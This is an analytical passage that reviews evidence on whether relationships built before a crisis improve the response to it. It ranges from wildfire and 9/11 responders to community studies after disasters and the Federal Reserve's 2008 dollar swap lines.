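Surveys about two unusually large fires, in Västmanland, Sweden, in 2014 and around Fort McMurray, Canada, in 2016, give a rough count of how many ties people form during a crisis. In each country, managers marked on a list of colleagues whom they had worked with before the fire and whom they worked with closely during it.

| Average per manager | Västmanland | Fort McMurray |
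|---|---|---|
| Ties from before the fire | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Close working ties during the fire | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Share of close working ties that were new | 46% | 18% |
| Share of earlier ties not in close use during the fire | 46% | 43% |

The Canadians started with twice as many ties but used only 2.6 more. There may be a limit to how many people a manager can usefully work with at once, so a very large network brings less benefit than its size suggests.

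The Canadians also rated their cooperation more highly, which fits the view that earlier ties help. But they worked under the Incident Command System, while the Swedes improvised a headquarters several days into the fire. A comparison of only two fires can't separate the effect of the ties from the effect of the system. Managers in both countries said that making contact with the people they needed had gone well, so having fewer earlier ties doesn't seem to have stopped the Swedes from finding one another.

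In both countries, new ties between strangers formed mainly around people who were already well connected or held a formal leadership post. People were more likely to revive an old tie when they had a colleague in common, as expected from Coleman's account of closed networks.

The Swedish case also shows that ties built before a crisis can go unused. The county had a forum in which agencies met four times a year to discuss cooperation, but one local official recalled that the group never came together during the fire and that people found themselves working with strangers from other parts of the county. Officials in Alberta had also built relationships deliberately, through exercises and informal meetings, but there the same people staffed the emergency centre.

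### Planned and improvised networks on 9/11

Fire managers usually have some idea of who will respond to a fire. The response in New York to the attacks of 11 September 2001 involved far more organisations than any list of expected responders. The Federal Response Plan, which set out how the national government would help in a disaster, had 27 signatories, including the American Red Cross. Faas and colleagues note that Louise Comfort and Naim Kapucu, who study emergency management, identified 456 organisations in the response from press accounts and the situation reports of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

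The plan covered only federal help, so nobody expected it to list every charity and building contractor. But 456 organisations make 103,740 possible pairs, too many for any programme of meetings to introduce. Plans can also be wrong about much smaller groups. Faas and colleagues cite Choi and Brower's finding that responders often expected to turn to someone other than the contact named in the official plan.

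Situation reports rarely state whether two organisations had worked together before, so it is hard to tell how many of the New York ties were new. Later studies based on similar records have the same limitation. *Evolving Structures of Interagency Collaboration in Disaster Response* (Shaik and Oussalah, 2025) used humanitarian reports to trace how cooperation between agencies changed after Cyclone Idai. *Social Media and Disaster Communication* (Vakirayi and Tanner, 2026) mapped online networks during the 2025 Palisades Fire and found that the resilient ones were moderately clustered. Such studies can describe how a network changes during a disaster, but not how much earlier acquaintance shaped it.

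In radio recordings from 17 groups of responders on 9/11, most of the people who ended up coordinating others had no formal coordinating role. An official who had met only the designated coordinators would therefore have known some of the people who mattered, but not many of the others. Communication among Port Authority police at the World Trade Center was also less disrupted than many people believed, and much of it concerned where colleagues were.

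Improvised networks can still depend on old relationships. On 9/11, ferries, tugs and private boats carried several hundred thousand people off Lower Manhattan, with no plan for an evacuation on that scale. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf interviewed participants and found that many of the captains already knew one another and all of them knew the harbour. A network study that treats each organisation as a single node would miss these ties, because two companies with no formal link may employ captains who have been friends for years.

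### The Pentagon and the World Trade Center

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, made the best-known official case for the value of relationships formed before a crisis. In its 2004 report, it judged the response at the Pentagon mainly a success and attributed this to strong professional relationships and trust among the responders, the use of the Incident Command System, and a regional approach to emergencies. Many of the agencies had trained and worked together at regional events. In September 2001, they were also preparing to protect the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

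The plane struck the Pentagon at 9:37, and the Arlington County fire department had set up command by 9:41. At 9:55 the commander ordered people away from the damaged section, which collapsed two minutes later without injuring any responders. In New York, 343 members of the fire department died. The 9/11 Commission found that the city's police and fire departments each considered themselves independent and were not prepared to coordinate on a major incident.

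The size of the event explains much of this contrast, as the Commission acknowledged. The Pentagon fire was a single incident near the ground, on a site that was fairly easy to secure. New York's firefighters had to climb towards fires about a thousand feet up in two towers, both of which collapsed. Better relationships with the police wouldn't have made those fires reachable, though they might have brought some firefighters warnings sooner.

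At the Pentagon, Arlington had to work with neighbouring counties and cities, the state of Virginia, the FBI and the military, while New York's police and firefighters answered to the same mayor. If involving many jurisdictions makes coordination harder, the Pentagon responders did well despite a disadvantage, which makes their relationships or their shared procedures look more important.

New York's departments, however, had responded to the same emergencies for decades and had long been rivals. Contact alone didn't produce cooperation, which fits Labianca, Brass and Gray's findings on bad relationships between groups.

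Communications failed at both the World Trade Centre and the Pentagon on 9/11. New York evacuated its emergency operations centre, which was in the trade centre complex, and lost it when the building collapsed that afternoon. At the Pentagon, mobile phones were of little use and radio channels were overloaded, but this did less harm because the commander could see the whole site from his post.

The effect of trust is hardest to separate from that of shared command procedures, because the joint exercises that introduced people to one another also taught them the procedures. Trust and procedures may also depend on each other to work. Donald Moynihan compared several emergencies run under the Incident Command System. According to Nowell et al., he found that earlier working relationships and trust strongly affected how well the system worked. He also found that responders often shared authority,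 even though the system formally has a single commander.

The Pentagon case can't show how much the relationships contributed, because the two sites differed in at least five ways. It does show how one relationship worked. The FBI's representative at the scene, Chris Combs, was a former firefighter who served as the bureau's liaison with local fire departments. When the FBI warned that another hijacked plane was approaching, trust made the commander quicker to order an evacuation. No plane came, and there were two more false alarms that day. Acting on the warning was sensible, but it pulled firefighters away from a burning building.

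### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, tested relationships on a larger scale. Comfort and her colleagues counted more than 500 organisations in the response. Carter Butts, Ryan Acton and Christopher Marcum used different documents and counted more than 1,500. This gap is a reason for caution, because the apparent share of planned or familiar partners depends heavily on which organisations a researcher includes.

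The House of Representatives committee that investigated the response to Hurricane Katrina put much of the blame on destroyed communications in its report, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006). The storm knocked out more than three million phone lines and 38 emergency call centres. Friendship between officials helps little when they can't reach each other, although friends may be better at guessing what the other would want. The committee also criticised shortages of trained staff. The national response plan was only eight months old, so officials had little time to practise it together before the storm.

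Moynihan's work suggests that size made these problems worse. He found that the command system struggled as networks grew larger and more diverse, and often failed to absorb new members. A group of colleagues who trust each other can manage the response to a county fire, but most participants in the Katrina response were necessarily outside any such group.

Some of the officials had met in advance. In July 2004, about 50 organisations spent five days in Baton Rouge planning the response to an imaginary hurricane, called Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Even if all of them took part in the real response, they made up less than a tenth of the organisations that Comfort counted. The House committee found that governments had only partly acted on the lessons of the exercise. It's therefore hard to say whether the relationships formed there were too few, too weak or of no help without boats and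 buses.

A fairer test would be to build such networks in some places before others. Gray et al. (2025), in *Oregon Resilience Hubs and Networks*, propose building response networks in Oregon before a disaster. If communities joined in a random order, then when the next disaster struck, researchers could compare those that already had a network with those still waiting for one.

The US Coast Guard, one of the few agencies whose reputation improved after Katrina, relied on standard training rather than acquaintance. It rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people, often with aircrews assembled from stations across the country. A pilot, a mechanic and a rescue swimmer who had never met could fly together because the service had trained them all in the same procedures. NASA's simulator experiment suggests that they might have done even better after a few days together.

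## Statistical studies of communities after disasters

Studies of responders mostly record how well people worked together, and few count who survived. Studies of whole towns and neighbourhoods count deaths, and some follow the survivors for years, but they measure relationships much more crudely because no researcher can map every friendship in a city.

### How to measure a community's ties

One common measure of social capital is voter turnout. Voting takes effort and brings little personal reward, so researchers assume that people who vote also tend to join in other community activities. Aldrich and Crook (2008) defend the measure in *Strong Civil Society as a Double-Edged Sword* with a survey of New Orleans residents, in which those who voted in presidential elections were more likely to take part in local organisations. The link was statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show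 it was strong.

Other researchers count clubs and charities per head. Such counts are easy to get, but they don't show how many people belong to each group or how often the members meet. Surveys are better because residents report directly whether they trust their neighbours and who would help them if they fell ill. But surveys are expensive, and few towns have one from just before a disaster.

All these measures describe the community as a whole. A high score may mean that everyone has a few friends nearby, or that half the residents are very close while the rest are isolated. Two towns with the same score could therefore fare quite differently in an earthquake.

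### Recovery in Tokyo, Kobe and Tamil Nadu

The 225 communities Aldrich studied were hit by four disasters. In an interview with Resilience, he lists forty neighbourhoods in Tokyo after the 1923 earthquake, nine wards in Kobe after the 1995 earthquake, some sixty villages in southeast India after the 2004 tsunami, and about 115 zip codes in and around New Orleans. About half of the communities are therefore in the New Orleans area. His study there with Crook examined where the authorities planned to put emergency trailers, rather than how well residents recovered.

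In *Social, Not Physical, Infrastructure* (2012), Aldrich measured the recovery of Tokyo neighbourhoods by how fast each regained population, and their social capital by turnout in local elections and the number of political demonstrations. These measures of social capital predicted the return of population better than earthquake damage, population density, wealth or education did.

Aldrich's Kobe study, *The power of people*, also used repopulation as its outcome. It followed the city's nine wards over time, controlled for factors including damage, density and economic conditions, and again found social capital to be the best predictor. However, nine communities is a small sample for comparing social capital with five other explanations, even though following them for 15 years would give 135 rows of data.

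In Kobe too, the measure of social capital may partly reflect the response to the disaster. Aldrich used the number of non-profit organisations per head. In 1998 Japan first gave small non-profit groups an easy route to legal status, partly because so many volunteers had come to Kobe after the earthquake. Yamamura (2013), in *Natural disasters and social capital formation*, found that the earthquake led people to invest more in social capital.

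Population isn't a perfect sign of recovery either. A ward can regain its numbers because newcomers move into new flats while its former residents stay away. Shimada (2014), working separately from Aldrich, studied employment in Kobe instead and found that both bonding and bridging social capital mattered for it.

A factor can also be the "best predictor" partly because it was measured more precisely than the others. If a researcher measures turnout precisely and damage roughly, damage will look less important than it was, because errors in measuring a cause usually make its estimated effect smaller. The studies of Tokyo and Kobe are better evidence that ties had some effect than that ties mattered more than money or damage.

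Many of the Indian villages, which are in Tamil Nadu, had a hamlet council, the *uur panchayat*, that dealt with aid organisations on behalf of its members. In *The Externalities of Strong Social Capital* (2011), Aldrich found that the councils sped their members' recovery but made recovery harder for people outside them, including women, migrants, Muslims and Dalits (those the caste system ranks lowest). These losses would not show in a village average, since the members' gains could outweigh them.

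### Who died in the 2011 tsunami

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off northeastern Japan and the tsunami it caused killed more than 18,000 people. In *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami* (2015), Aldrich and Sawada studied 133 municipalities on the region's Pacific side, where the share of residents who died ranged from zero to ten percent. They found that three things strongly influenced the death rate: the height of the tsunami, the municipality's social capital, and its support for the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan for most of the post-war period. Aldrich wrote in *Social capital drives resilience* (2015) that places with more trust and better ties lost fewer people.

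Wave height is a good control because it measures the danger directly, but the danger can vary within a unit as large as a municipality. The same wave may destroy a town's harbour and spare its hillside, and researchers can't tell from a town-wide average whether the trusting residents lived by the water or up the hill.

Ye and Aldrich (2019) therefore repeated the analysis with neighbourhoods. They found lower mortality among people over 65 where social capital was higher, but no visible benefit for younger people or for communities whose residents were wealthier and better educated.

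Because this result is limited to older residents, it is in some ways more convincing than a general one would have been. The earthquake had warned everyone, and healthy adults could reach high ground by themselves, but many older people needed someone to knock on the door and drive or carry them. If the apparent effect of social capital had really come from better sea walls or sirens, younger residents should have benefited as well. However, older people who belong to clubs may be fitter than those who don't, and so better able to walk uphill without help.

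### The Iwanuma survey

In August 2010, seven months before the tsunami, researchers sent a questionnaire to all 8,576 residents aged 65 or over in Iwanuma, a city of about 44,000 people some 80 km from the epicentre. The city was one of 31 sites in a national study of healthy ageing. The questionnaire asked about health, habits and social connections, and about 59% of the residents replied. According to *Long-term Trends in Mental Health Disorders*, the respondents matched the city's older population in sex, age and employment. The tsunami then flooded 48% of the city's land and killed about 180 people.

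The Iwanuma survey asked about friends and neighbours before the tsunami, so neither the loss of a house nor later depression could have affected the answers. This meets Portes's demand for evidence that the social capital existed before its supposed effects. A survey taken after the disaster couldn't have replaced it, because it would have missed the people who died, and depressed survivors may remember having had less support than they did. A disaster also changes ties, as it did in Kobe, and scatters neighbours whose houses it destroys.

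In October 2013 the researchers went back to the 4,380 respondents who were still alive, in the area and well enough to take part, and 81% answered again. *Pre-disaster social support is protective for onset of post-disaster depression* reports that older people who had social support before the tsunami were less likely to become depressed after it. In another analysis, the team found fewer severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress among people whose neighbourhoods had been more cohesive beforehand.

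The early survey rules out reverse causation, but other causes remain possible. A cheerful, healthy person may have more friends and also cope better with losing a home. The researchers could adjust for the health and income people reported in 2010, but not for everything that makes someone resilient.

The Iwanuma study also provides little evidence about who survives, because only 34 of the people who answered in 2010 died on the day of the tsunami. If the better-connected half had been a fifth less likely to die than the other half, there would have been about 15 deaths in the better-connected half and 19 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study is mainly about the following years, when support from friends has time to help.

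The same data provide rare evidence on whether authorities can deliberately preserve ties. Some people who had lost their homes moved into temporary housing as a group, while others moved individually, either by lottery or by their own arrangements. In *Residential Relocation and Change in Social Capital* (2017), Hikichi and colleagues found that people who moved as a group socialised more afterwards than before, while those who moved individually socialised less. The samples were small, with only 79 people who moved in groups and 96 who moved individually.

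### The Chicago heat wave

In July 1995, a week of extreme heat caused 739 more deaths than normal in Chicago. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg, first in *Denaturalizing disaster* and then in his book *Heat Wave*, argued that social conditions had determined who died. His best-known evidence compares the adjoining neighbourhoods of North Lawndale and South Lawndale, also called Little Village. They had similar numbers of older people, and similar shares of them lived alone or in poverty. Yet 19 people died in North Lawndale (40 per 100,000) and three in Little Village (4 per 100,000).

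*Hot in the City* (Healy, 2005), a review of Klinenberg's book, makes clear that he attributed the low number of deaths in Little Village to its busy streets and shops, though many readers take it as proof that friends and family save lives. Older people there felt safe going out and could cool down in an air-conditioned store, while in North Lawndale, with its empty lots and violent crime, many were afraid to leave home. Little Village was mostly Latino, and Klinenberg rejected the popular explanation that Latino families are closer. The older white residents who remained from the time when Little Village was Polish had few links to their neighbours but didn't die in large numbers either, which supports an effect of the place more than an effect of ties.

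Healy, one of the comparison's critics, objected that a single matched pair can't support so strong a conclusion when so many things might explain the difference. A tenfold gap is unlikely to be luck, even with so few deaths. But North Lawndale had lost more than half its population between 1970 and 1990 while Little Village had grown by a third, and any of the changes that came with this could have contributed to the gap. Healy also noted that very few people died in a milder heat wave in Chicago a few weeks later. The neighbourhoods can't have changed much in that time, but the city's agencies had changed and coordinated well.

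The sociologist Mitchell Duneier instead accused Klinenberg of the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about the groups they belong to. To find out why particular people had died, Duneier went to their homes and interviewed relatives and neighbours. Klinenberg replied that quick interviews years after the event yield hearsay.

*Heat-related deaths during the July 1995 heat wave in Chicago* compared each of 339 people who died with a survivor of similar age from the same neighbourhood. The odds of dying were 2.3 times as high for people who lived alone and 6.7 times as high for those who didn't leave home each day. People with friends nearby had a lower risk. Some of the victims may have stayed in because they were already ill, which would exaggerate the effect of staying in. Because the study matched people by neighbourhood, it can't test Klinenberg's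 claim that the neighbourhood itself mattered.

Christopher Browning and colleagues tested that claim across the city. They measured collective efficacy, the extent to which residents trust, help and feel responsible for one another. According to Ohio State University's *Heat Waves Kill In Areas Without Businesses To Draw Out Elderly* (2006), people in poor neighbourhoods generally did better where collective efficacy was high, but older residents got no such benefit in the heat wave. Deaths were higher where shops were boarded up or had been replaced by bars and liquor stores. These areas had no excess deaths in the July weeks of other years.

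According to HealthDay, Klinenberg thought the findings appeared valid. They fit his emphasis on shops and streets, but count against the popular version of his argument, in which neighbours who know one another look after one another. Browning's explanation was that people would have helped but didn't realise the older residents were in danger. This may also be why neighbourly ties seem to have saved older people in Japan but not in Chicago, since everyone feels an earthquake, while neighbours may not notice that someone indoors is dying of heat.

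If the problem was that people didn't know who was isolated, a programme that looks for isolated people might do better than general goodwill. A programme in Rome tried to reduce isolation among all residents over 80 in selected districts. *The Effectiveness of Intervening on Social Isolation to Reduce Mortality* compared seven urban areas and found that deaths rose less in hot summers where the programme operated, even after adjusting for property income, winter mortality and the share of residents over 90. The districts were not assigned at random, and the researchers call for randomised trials. Even so, this is some of the only evidence from a real emergency on whether building relationships beforehand improves outcomes.

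### Covid-19 in Europe

Social capital can also do harm in a pandemic, because meeting people spreads the disease. In *Social Capital and the Spread of Covid-19* (2021), Bartscher, Seitz and colleagues compared areas within each of seven European countries, again measuring social capital mainly by voter turnout. At first, areas with more social capital tended to have more cases, presumably because people there had more contact. Once the danger was known, cases grew more slowly in those areas, and they had fewer cases overall by the end of the first wave.

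In Italy, which the researchers studied more closely, residents of areas with high social capital also cut their travel more. They seem to have been more willing to accept inconvenience for the sake of strangers. This willingness fits Putnam's definition of social capital, which includes shared norms. It isn't evidence that having particular friends helps in a crisis, because people needed to stay away from their friends for several months.

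### Keeping the trailers out

Hurricane Katrina damaged about 434,000 homes in the New Orleans area, and the city and FEMA needed places for thousands of trailers. Almost everyone agreed that people needed housing, but many did not want it in their own neighborhoods. At Lakewood Estates, residents formed a chain of people and vehicles to stop federal workers from surveying a site.

Aldrich and Crook asked which areas the authorities chose. They took the list of approved sites from June 2006, sorted it into 114 zip codes and measured social capital by turnout in the 2004 presidential election, so the measure predates the storm. They controlled for race, education, house prices, unemployment, population density and flood damage, among other things. In their model, the expected number of trailers is

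$$\text{trailers} = e^{\,a - 5.26V + \dots}$$

where $V$ is turnout as a fraction and the dots stand for the controls. A typical difference in turnout between two areas, one standard deviation, was 6.4 percentage points. Since $e^{-5.26 \times 0.064} \approx 0.71$, an area with turnout that much higher would get about 29% fewer trailers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 41%.

Aldrich and Crook predict as many as 1,200 trailers for an area with 30% turnout and fewer than 100 for one with 80%. But actual turnout ranged only from 39% to 77%, so both predictions lie outside the data. Within that range, their model implies about seven times as many trailers in the area with the lowest turnout as in the one with the highest.

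Ties between neighbours may not be the reason, since politicians want to please people who vote, whether or not they know one another. The mayor of New Orleans had won re-election only weeks before the date of the list. Aldrich and Crook checked turnout in that election and found no measurable effect on trailers, but only 17 of their zip codes had voting districts in the city. The data also include only zip codes with at least one approved site, so any area that kept trailers out completely would be missing.

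On either explanation, the areas that did well did so partly because other areas had to take the trailers. Aldrich and Crook add that when a city spends time looking for sites where nobody will object, it has less time for rebuilding. Well-connected neighbourhoods can therefore recover quickly while slowing the recovery of the city as a whole.

### From neighbours to officials

Social capital works differently among neighbours than among government ministers. In *Social Capital in Post Disaster Recovery*, Aldrich describes three ways in which ties help a community. Neighbours provide mutual aid and a kind of informal insurance. Their ties also help them act together when each would rather leave the work to others. Finally, people with strong ties to a place are less inclined to leave it and more willing to speak up for it.

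Mutual aid between neighbours is a poor model for officials, because a neighbour can lend his own spare room without asking anyone, whereas a central banker would be lending public money. The third mechanism has no obvious equivalent among officials, since a finance minister doesn't choose whether to move back to the country after a crisis.

Collective action is a closer parallel to relations between governments. Residents of a ruined street have nobody to order them to clear it, so they depend on trust and on the fear of looking selfish, much as governments do with one another. Within a single government, orders can partly replace these. By this reasoning, ties should matter more between countries than between two departments under the same president, though none of the community studies tests this.

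Also, even a perfect estimate of how trust affects the average town wouldn't give the odds that one particular friendship will help. A trusting town contains thousands of relationships, so if half of them are useless in an earthquake, the rest may still save lives, but two heads of government have only one relationship, and it may fail. Duneier's complaint about the ecological fallacy therefore applies with more force to the two leaders than it did in Chicago.

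Browning's explanation for Chicago does seem to apply to regulators too, since two who like each other will not act any sooner on a bank failure that neither has noticed. Leaders who favour people they already know would probably also exclude others, as happened in New Orleans and Tamil Nadu.

Linking ties, which connect residents to people in power, involve both kinds of relationship. Jacquelyn Clarkson, a New Orleans councilwoman, predicted early on that the area around the Lakewood Country Club would come off the list of trailer sites because its organised residents would apply pressure. She saw this as officials knowing their districts. Research on linking ties is the community research closest to the ties that leaders use in a crisis, but it mostly measures who got help and which areas got trailers. It provides little evidence on whether anyone made decisions faster.

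## Interviews, transcripts and regressions on the 2008 dollar swap lines

The 2008 swap lines give a closer view of ties between leaders than studies of towns can. Some of the officials who arranged them had known one another for decades, and the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) kept transcripts of its policy committee's meetings. The Fed agreed to lend dollars to fourteen central banks and turned down at least seven others, so the outcomes also differed.

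### How foreign banks ran short of dollars

Before the crisis, many European banks used short-term dollar loans to buy American mortgage securities and other dollar assets. They had to keep borrowing, because the loans fell due long before the assets paid out. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage investments, and lenders became wary of any bank that might own similar investments.

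The shortage became much worse when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Savers withdrew money from the American funds that had been lending to banks. These funds lost a fifth of their assets within about six weeks, according to a staff briefing in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008), the transcript of a policy committee meeting. At the same meeting, a New York Fed official explained that lenders were refusing even banks they thought sound, because they couldn't be sure others would keep lending to those banks.

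A central bank normally helps a sound bank in this position by lending it newly created money. But the European Central Bank (ECB) can create only euros, and the banks owed dollars.

A swap line gets round this. Suppose a euro is worth $1.40 and the Fed gives the ECB $14 billion in exchange for €10 billion. The ECB then lends the dollars to banks in the euro area, and decides which banks qualify and what collateral they must offer. After 84 days the ECB returns the $14 billion with interest, which at 2% a year comes to about $65 million, and gets back its €10 billion. Both sides use the original exchange rate, so neither gains or loses if the euro has moved.

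The Fed could lose money only if the ECB failed to repay. If that happened and the euro had fallen to $1.25, the Fed would be left with €10 billion worth $12.5 billion, $1.5 billion short. Nathan Sheets, the Fed's chief international economist, told the committee that a loss required three unlikely events: the commercial banks default, their central bank refuses to cover the debt, and its currency falls sharply. He described this as multiplying very small possibilities, which is a little too comforting because the three tend to happen together in a collapsing economy.

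By late October 2008, foreign central banks had drawn nearly $500 billion. Staff charts for the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* show $280 billion outstanding to the ECB, $80 billion to the Bank of England, $50 billion to the Bank of Japan and $67 billion to five other central banks.

### The case that trust decided who got a line

Aditi Sahasrabuddhe argues that trust between governors affected who received these loans and on what terms. She developed the argument in a working paper, *This Time It's Personal* (2022), a journal article, *Central Bankers in Crisis* (2024), and her book *Bankers' Trust*. In her account, governors whom the Fed's leaders trusted strongly got the best terms, those with looser ties got lines with limits, and those without ties had to find more expensive help, such as a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

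The book sorts the requests like this:

| The Fed's answer | Central banks |
|---|---|
| Line with no further approval needed | ECB, Switzerland (December 2007); Canada, United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Denmark, Norway, Sweden (September 2008); New Zealand (October 2008) |
| Line with limits and approval for each drawing | Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea (October 2008) |
| Refusal | Chile, Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru, Turkey |

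The pattern fits her theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that the Fed set terms by type of economy. All ten lines in the first row went to economies the Fed classed as advanced, and all four in the second went to economies it classed as emerging. The terms alone therefore can't show whether the Fed was judging the governors or their economies.

Her main evidence is 20 interviews conducted between the autumn of 2018 and the summer of 2020. She spoke to five people who led central banks during the crisis (Ben Bernanke of the Fed, Mervyn King of the Bank of England, Jean-Claude Trichet of the ECB, Masaaki Shirakawa of the Bank of Japan and Duvvuri Subbarao of the Reserve Bank of India) and to fifteen deputies, committee members and staff. Most came from countries that received a swap line. People she approached in Mexico, Iceland and elsewhere declined or didn't reply, though one Icelandic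 official talked to her. The book adds some anonymous officials from Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, but it rests largely on the same research as the article, so neither independently confirms the other.

Sahasrabuddhe checked her interviews against the Fed's transcripts and press reports, and found no important discrepancies. She also points out that central bankers had a reason to play down their friendships, since critics were already attacking the swap lines as undemocratic. This is a fair point, but they may also have exaggerated the role of those friendships, because people like to think their own judgement of character helped save the world economy.

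As another check, she told later interviewees, with permission, what earlier ones had said and asked whether they remembered it the same way. This can expose a false account, but ten years after the event it can also lead interviewees to adopt the account they have just heard. The transcripts are better evidence because the speakers didn't yet know how the crisis would end.

### A walk to dinner in South Africa

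One story from the interviews is about Paul Tucker, a senior official at the Bank of England, and Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chair, who had got to know each other mainly at Bank for International Settlements meetings in Basel. On the way to a formal dinner in South Africa, they talked long and frankly about the dollar shortage and how central banks could show a united front while each did what suited its own markets. Tucker sensed that the Fed would be willing to act jointly. Official talks followed, and a few weeks later several central banks announced measures together. Kohn separately told Sahasrabuddhe that the relationship had been "very useful" under stress.

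The tie helped by letting each man test an idea before his institution had committed to anything, which is hard to do in a formal letter. The tie also came partly from an institution, since the meetings in Basel exist so that central bankers can talk.

But the order of the lines does not fit the theory well. The first two, in December 2007, went to the ECB and the Swiss National Bank. The Bank of England signed nine months later, even though Tucker was close to Kohn and King had known Bernanke since their days at MIT. King at first opposed emergency lending because he believed it encouraged banks to take reckless risks, and here his opinions seem to have counted for more than his friendships.

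King gave his relationship with Roger Ferguson, Kohn's predecessor, as an example of a useful tie. The two arranged a dollar swap within two days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ferguson had left the post by the time of the financial crisis, but King suggested that the later lines came about in a similar way, so the 2001 swap may have served as a precedent even after Ferguson left.

The negotiations also moved faster as the crisis worsened. Bernanke told his committee on 18 September 2007 that he and Trichet had discussed combining dollar auctions with a swap line, but reluctance among important people at both banks delayed the line until December. A year later, in the month that Lehman failed, the Fed agreed seven new lines. Japan's was running within a few days, and Shirakawa attributes this speed to strong mutual trust. He had become governor only that year, though he had spent decades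 in central banking. Bernanke and Trichet had known each other throughout, but waiting had become riskier by the second autumn.

A proper test of speed would compare how long the Fed took to answer governors its officials knew with how long it took to answer those they didn't. That requires the date of each request, but *Bankers' Trust* lists only the date each line was signed.

### Trichet's "personal appeal"

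The swap lines expired in February 2010. In May, as the Greek debt crisis spread, Bernanke called his committee to an unscheduled conference on a Sunday. He told members that Trichet had telephoned the day before with what Bernanke called a "personal appeal" to reopen the lines, and that King and Shirakawa had made personal calls that morning. Trichet had also told Bernanke in confidence about decisions the ECB's board had just taken.

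This is the strongest piece of evidence for Sahasrabuddhe's argument, because Bernanke said it at the time, in private, to the people whose votes he needed. He evidently thought the personal nature of the request would have some influence on them. The call also passed on sensitive information early.

Other Fed officials gave a different reason for the decision. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2010) said the lines would improve dollar funding markets and stop the strains from spreading. Soon afterwards, the reporter Steven Beckner recorded Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, saying that the Fed had acted because illiquid markets in Europe were becoming a danger to American ones, not "out of any special love for Europe". Kocherlakota was speaking to an American public that disliked bailouts, so he had good reason to stress American interests. Still, his explanation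 would have justified the lines whether or not Fed officials knew Trichet personally.

The Fed reopened lines with Canada and Switzerland on the same day, and neither country's governor was among the three callers Bernanke named. Japan is better evidence that friendship mattered. Shirakawa told Sahasrabuddhe that the European trouble had not reached Japan and that the Fed saw no need for a line, but that his close relationship with Bernanke made it much simpler to ask. The Fed might have wanted Japan in the group anyway, since leaving out one of the largest financial centres would have raised questions.

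Sahasrabuddhe concludes that the governors could not have reopened the lines without their personal connections. The record supports only the weaker claim that the connections made the request easier to make and perhaps to grant.

### Mexico's line

Mexico, India and Iceland matter more for the argument, because it was less obvious what the Fed should do about them. In October 2008 the committee considered lines of $30 billion each for Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore. Sheets gave three reasons for the lines: these economies were large or financially important, they had followed sensible policies and were suffering from other countries' troubles, and a line would probably help. Mexico, Brazil and South Korea each had a GDP of around $1 trillion.

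Sahasrabuddhe doesn't think these reasons explain Mexico's line. Mexico was not yet short of dollars, it already had a small swap line under a North American agreement, and most of its big banks belonged to European groups that could get dollars through the ECB. Her interviewees talked instead about their friendship with Guillermo Ortiz, the governor of Mexico's central bank. When she asked why the Fed had spared Mexico the stigma of going to the IMF, one former committee member answered, "That's what you get when you go to dinner parties."

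The transcript gives some support to this. Ortiz had visited and made his case in person, and Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed called him a very good central bank governor. Kohn and Sheets passed on Ortiz's assurance that Mexico would use its own reserves first, and neither questioned it.

But the transcript also contains many impersonal reasons. Fisher first argued that Mexico mattered to American national security and that the two economies were closely linked. The American bank Citigroup owned Banamex, one of Mexico's largest banks. Bernanke had spoken to the secretaries of the Treasury and of state, and reported that both thought these were the right four countries.

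One quotation in *Bankers' Trust* also looks different in context. The book quotes Fisher and others as saying that it would be "an insult to these four parties" to refuse them a line. In the transcript, Fisher was objecting to a suggestion that the Fed should take American government bonds as security for the loans. Nobody had just proposed refusing the lines. His remark shows concern for the borrowers' feelings, but it isn't evidence that the committee approved the lines to avoid offending friends.

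The Fed had enough protection that it didn't need much faith in the governors of the borrowing central banks. It limited each drawing to $5 billion, had to approve each one, and kept the right to seize other assets that the borrowers held at the New York Fed. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, also said these countries' large dollar reserves might make them safer borrowers than the Europeans.

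The other three emerging markets fit the theory less well than Mexico. Fisher called Brazil "the dodgiest of the lot" but still voted for its swap line. A former Brazilian central banker who had taken no part in the negotiations guessed that the governor's years in American finance had helped. For Singapore, the evidence is a remark that its founding leader would have found the IMF beneath his dignity. The chapter describes no friendship with the governor of South Korea's central bank.

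### India and Iceland

India is the best case for the theory. Its GDP was also above $1 trillion, and American banks had more at stake there than in several countries that got a line. Sheets told the committee that if it went beyond the four, India would be next. Some of Sahasrabuddhe's interviewees thought India's chances suffered because Subbarao had no close relationship with Bernanke. Subbarao had come from the finance ministry and described himself as an outsider. He recalled that rich countries' central bankers held informal, invitation-only dinners in Basel, and that a few of them often settled matters before the wider meetings began.

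Sheets gave a different reason for stopping at four: India's financial system was less developed and less connected to the rest of the world. Subbarao had taken office only in September 2008, about eight weeks before the meeting, so he had had little time to build relationships. The case would be stronger evidence about trust if his predecessor had been close to Bernanke and India had still failed to get a swap line, or if Subbarao had served for years and India had got one.

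India got a dollar swap line from Japan in 2008. Sahasrabuddhe attributes this to the trust between Subbarao and Shirakawa, who said of him, "I like him, and he's extremely intelligent." The book gives only the year of the agreement. If the two countries signed before September, when Subbarao became governor, his friendship with Shirakawa can't be the cause, though Shirakawa also spoke warmly of the previous governor, Y. V. Reddy. The strong economic relations between Japan and India could also explain the swap line, and Shirakawa praised Subbarao more than ten years later, after the arrangement had gone well.

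Foreign central bankers clearly distrusted Iceland. Its central bank governor, Davíð Oddsson, was a former prime minister with no training in economics. According to an Icelandic official, King refused to help because he didn't trust Oddsson, and Trichet phoned Oddsson in a fury when he learned that Icelandic banks had quietly been funding themselves through the ECB. Sweden's governor, Stefan Ingves, said that Iceland signed up to reforms and then "delivered nothing".

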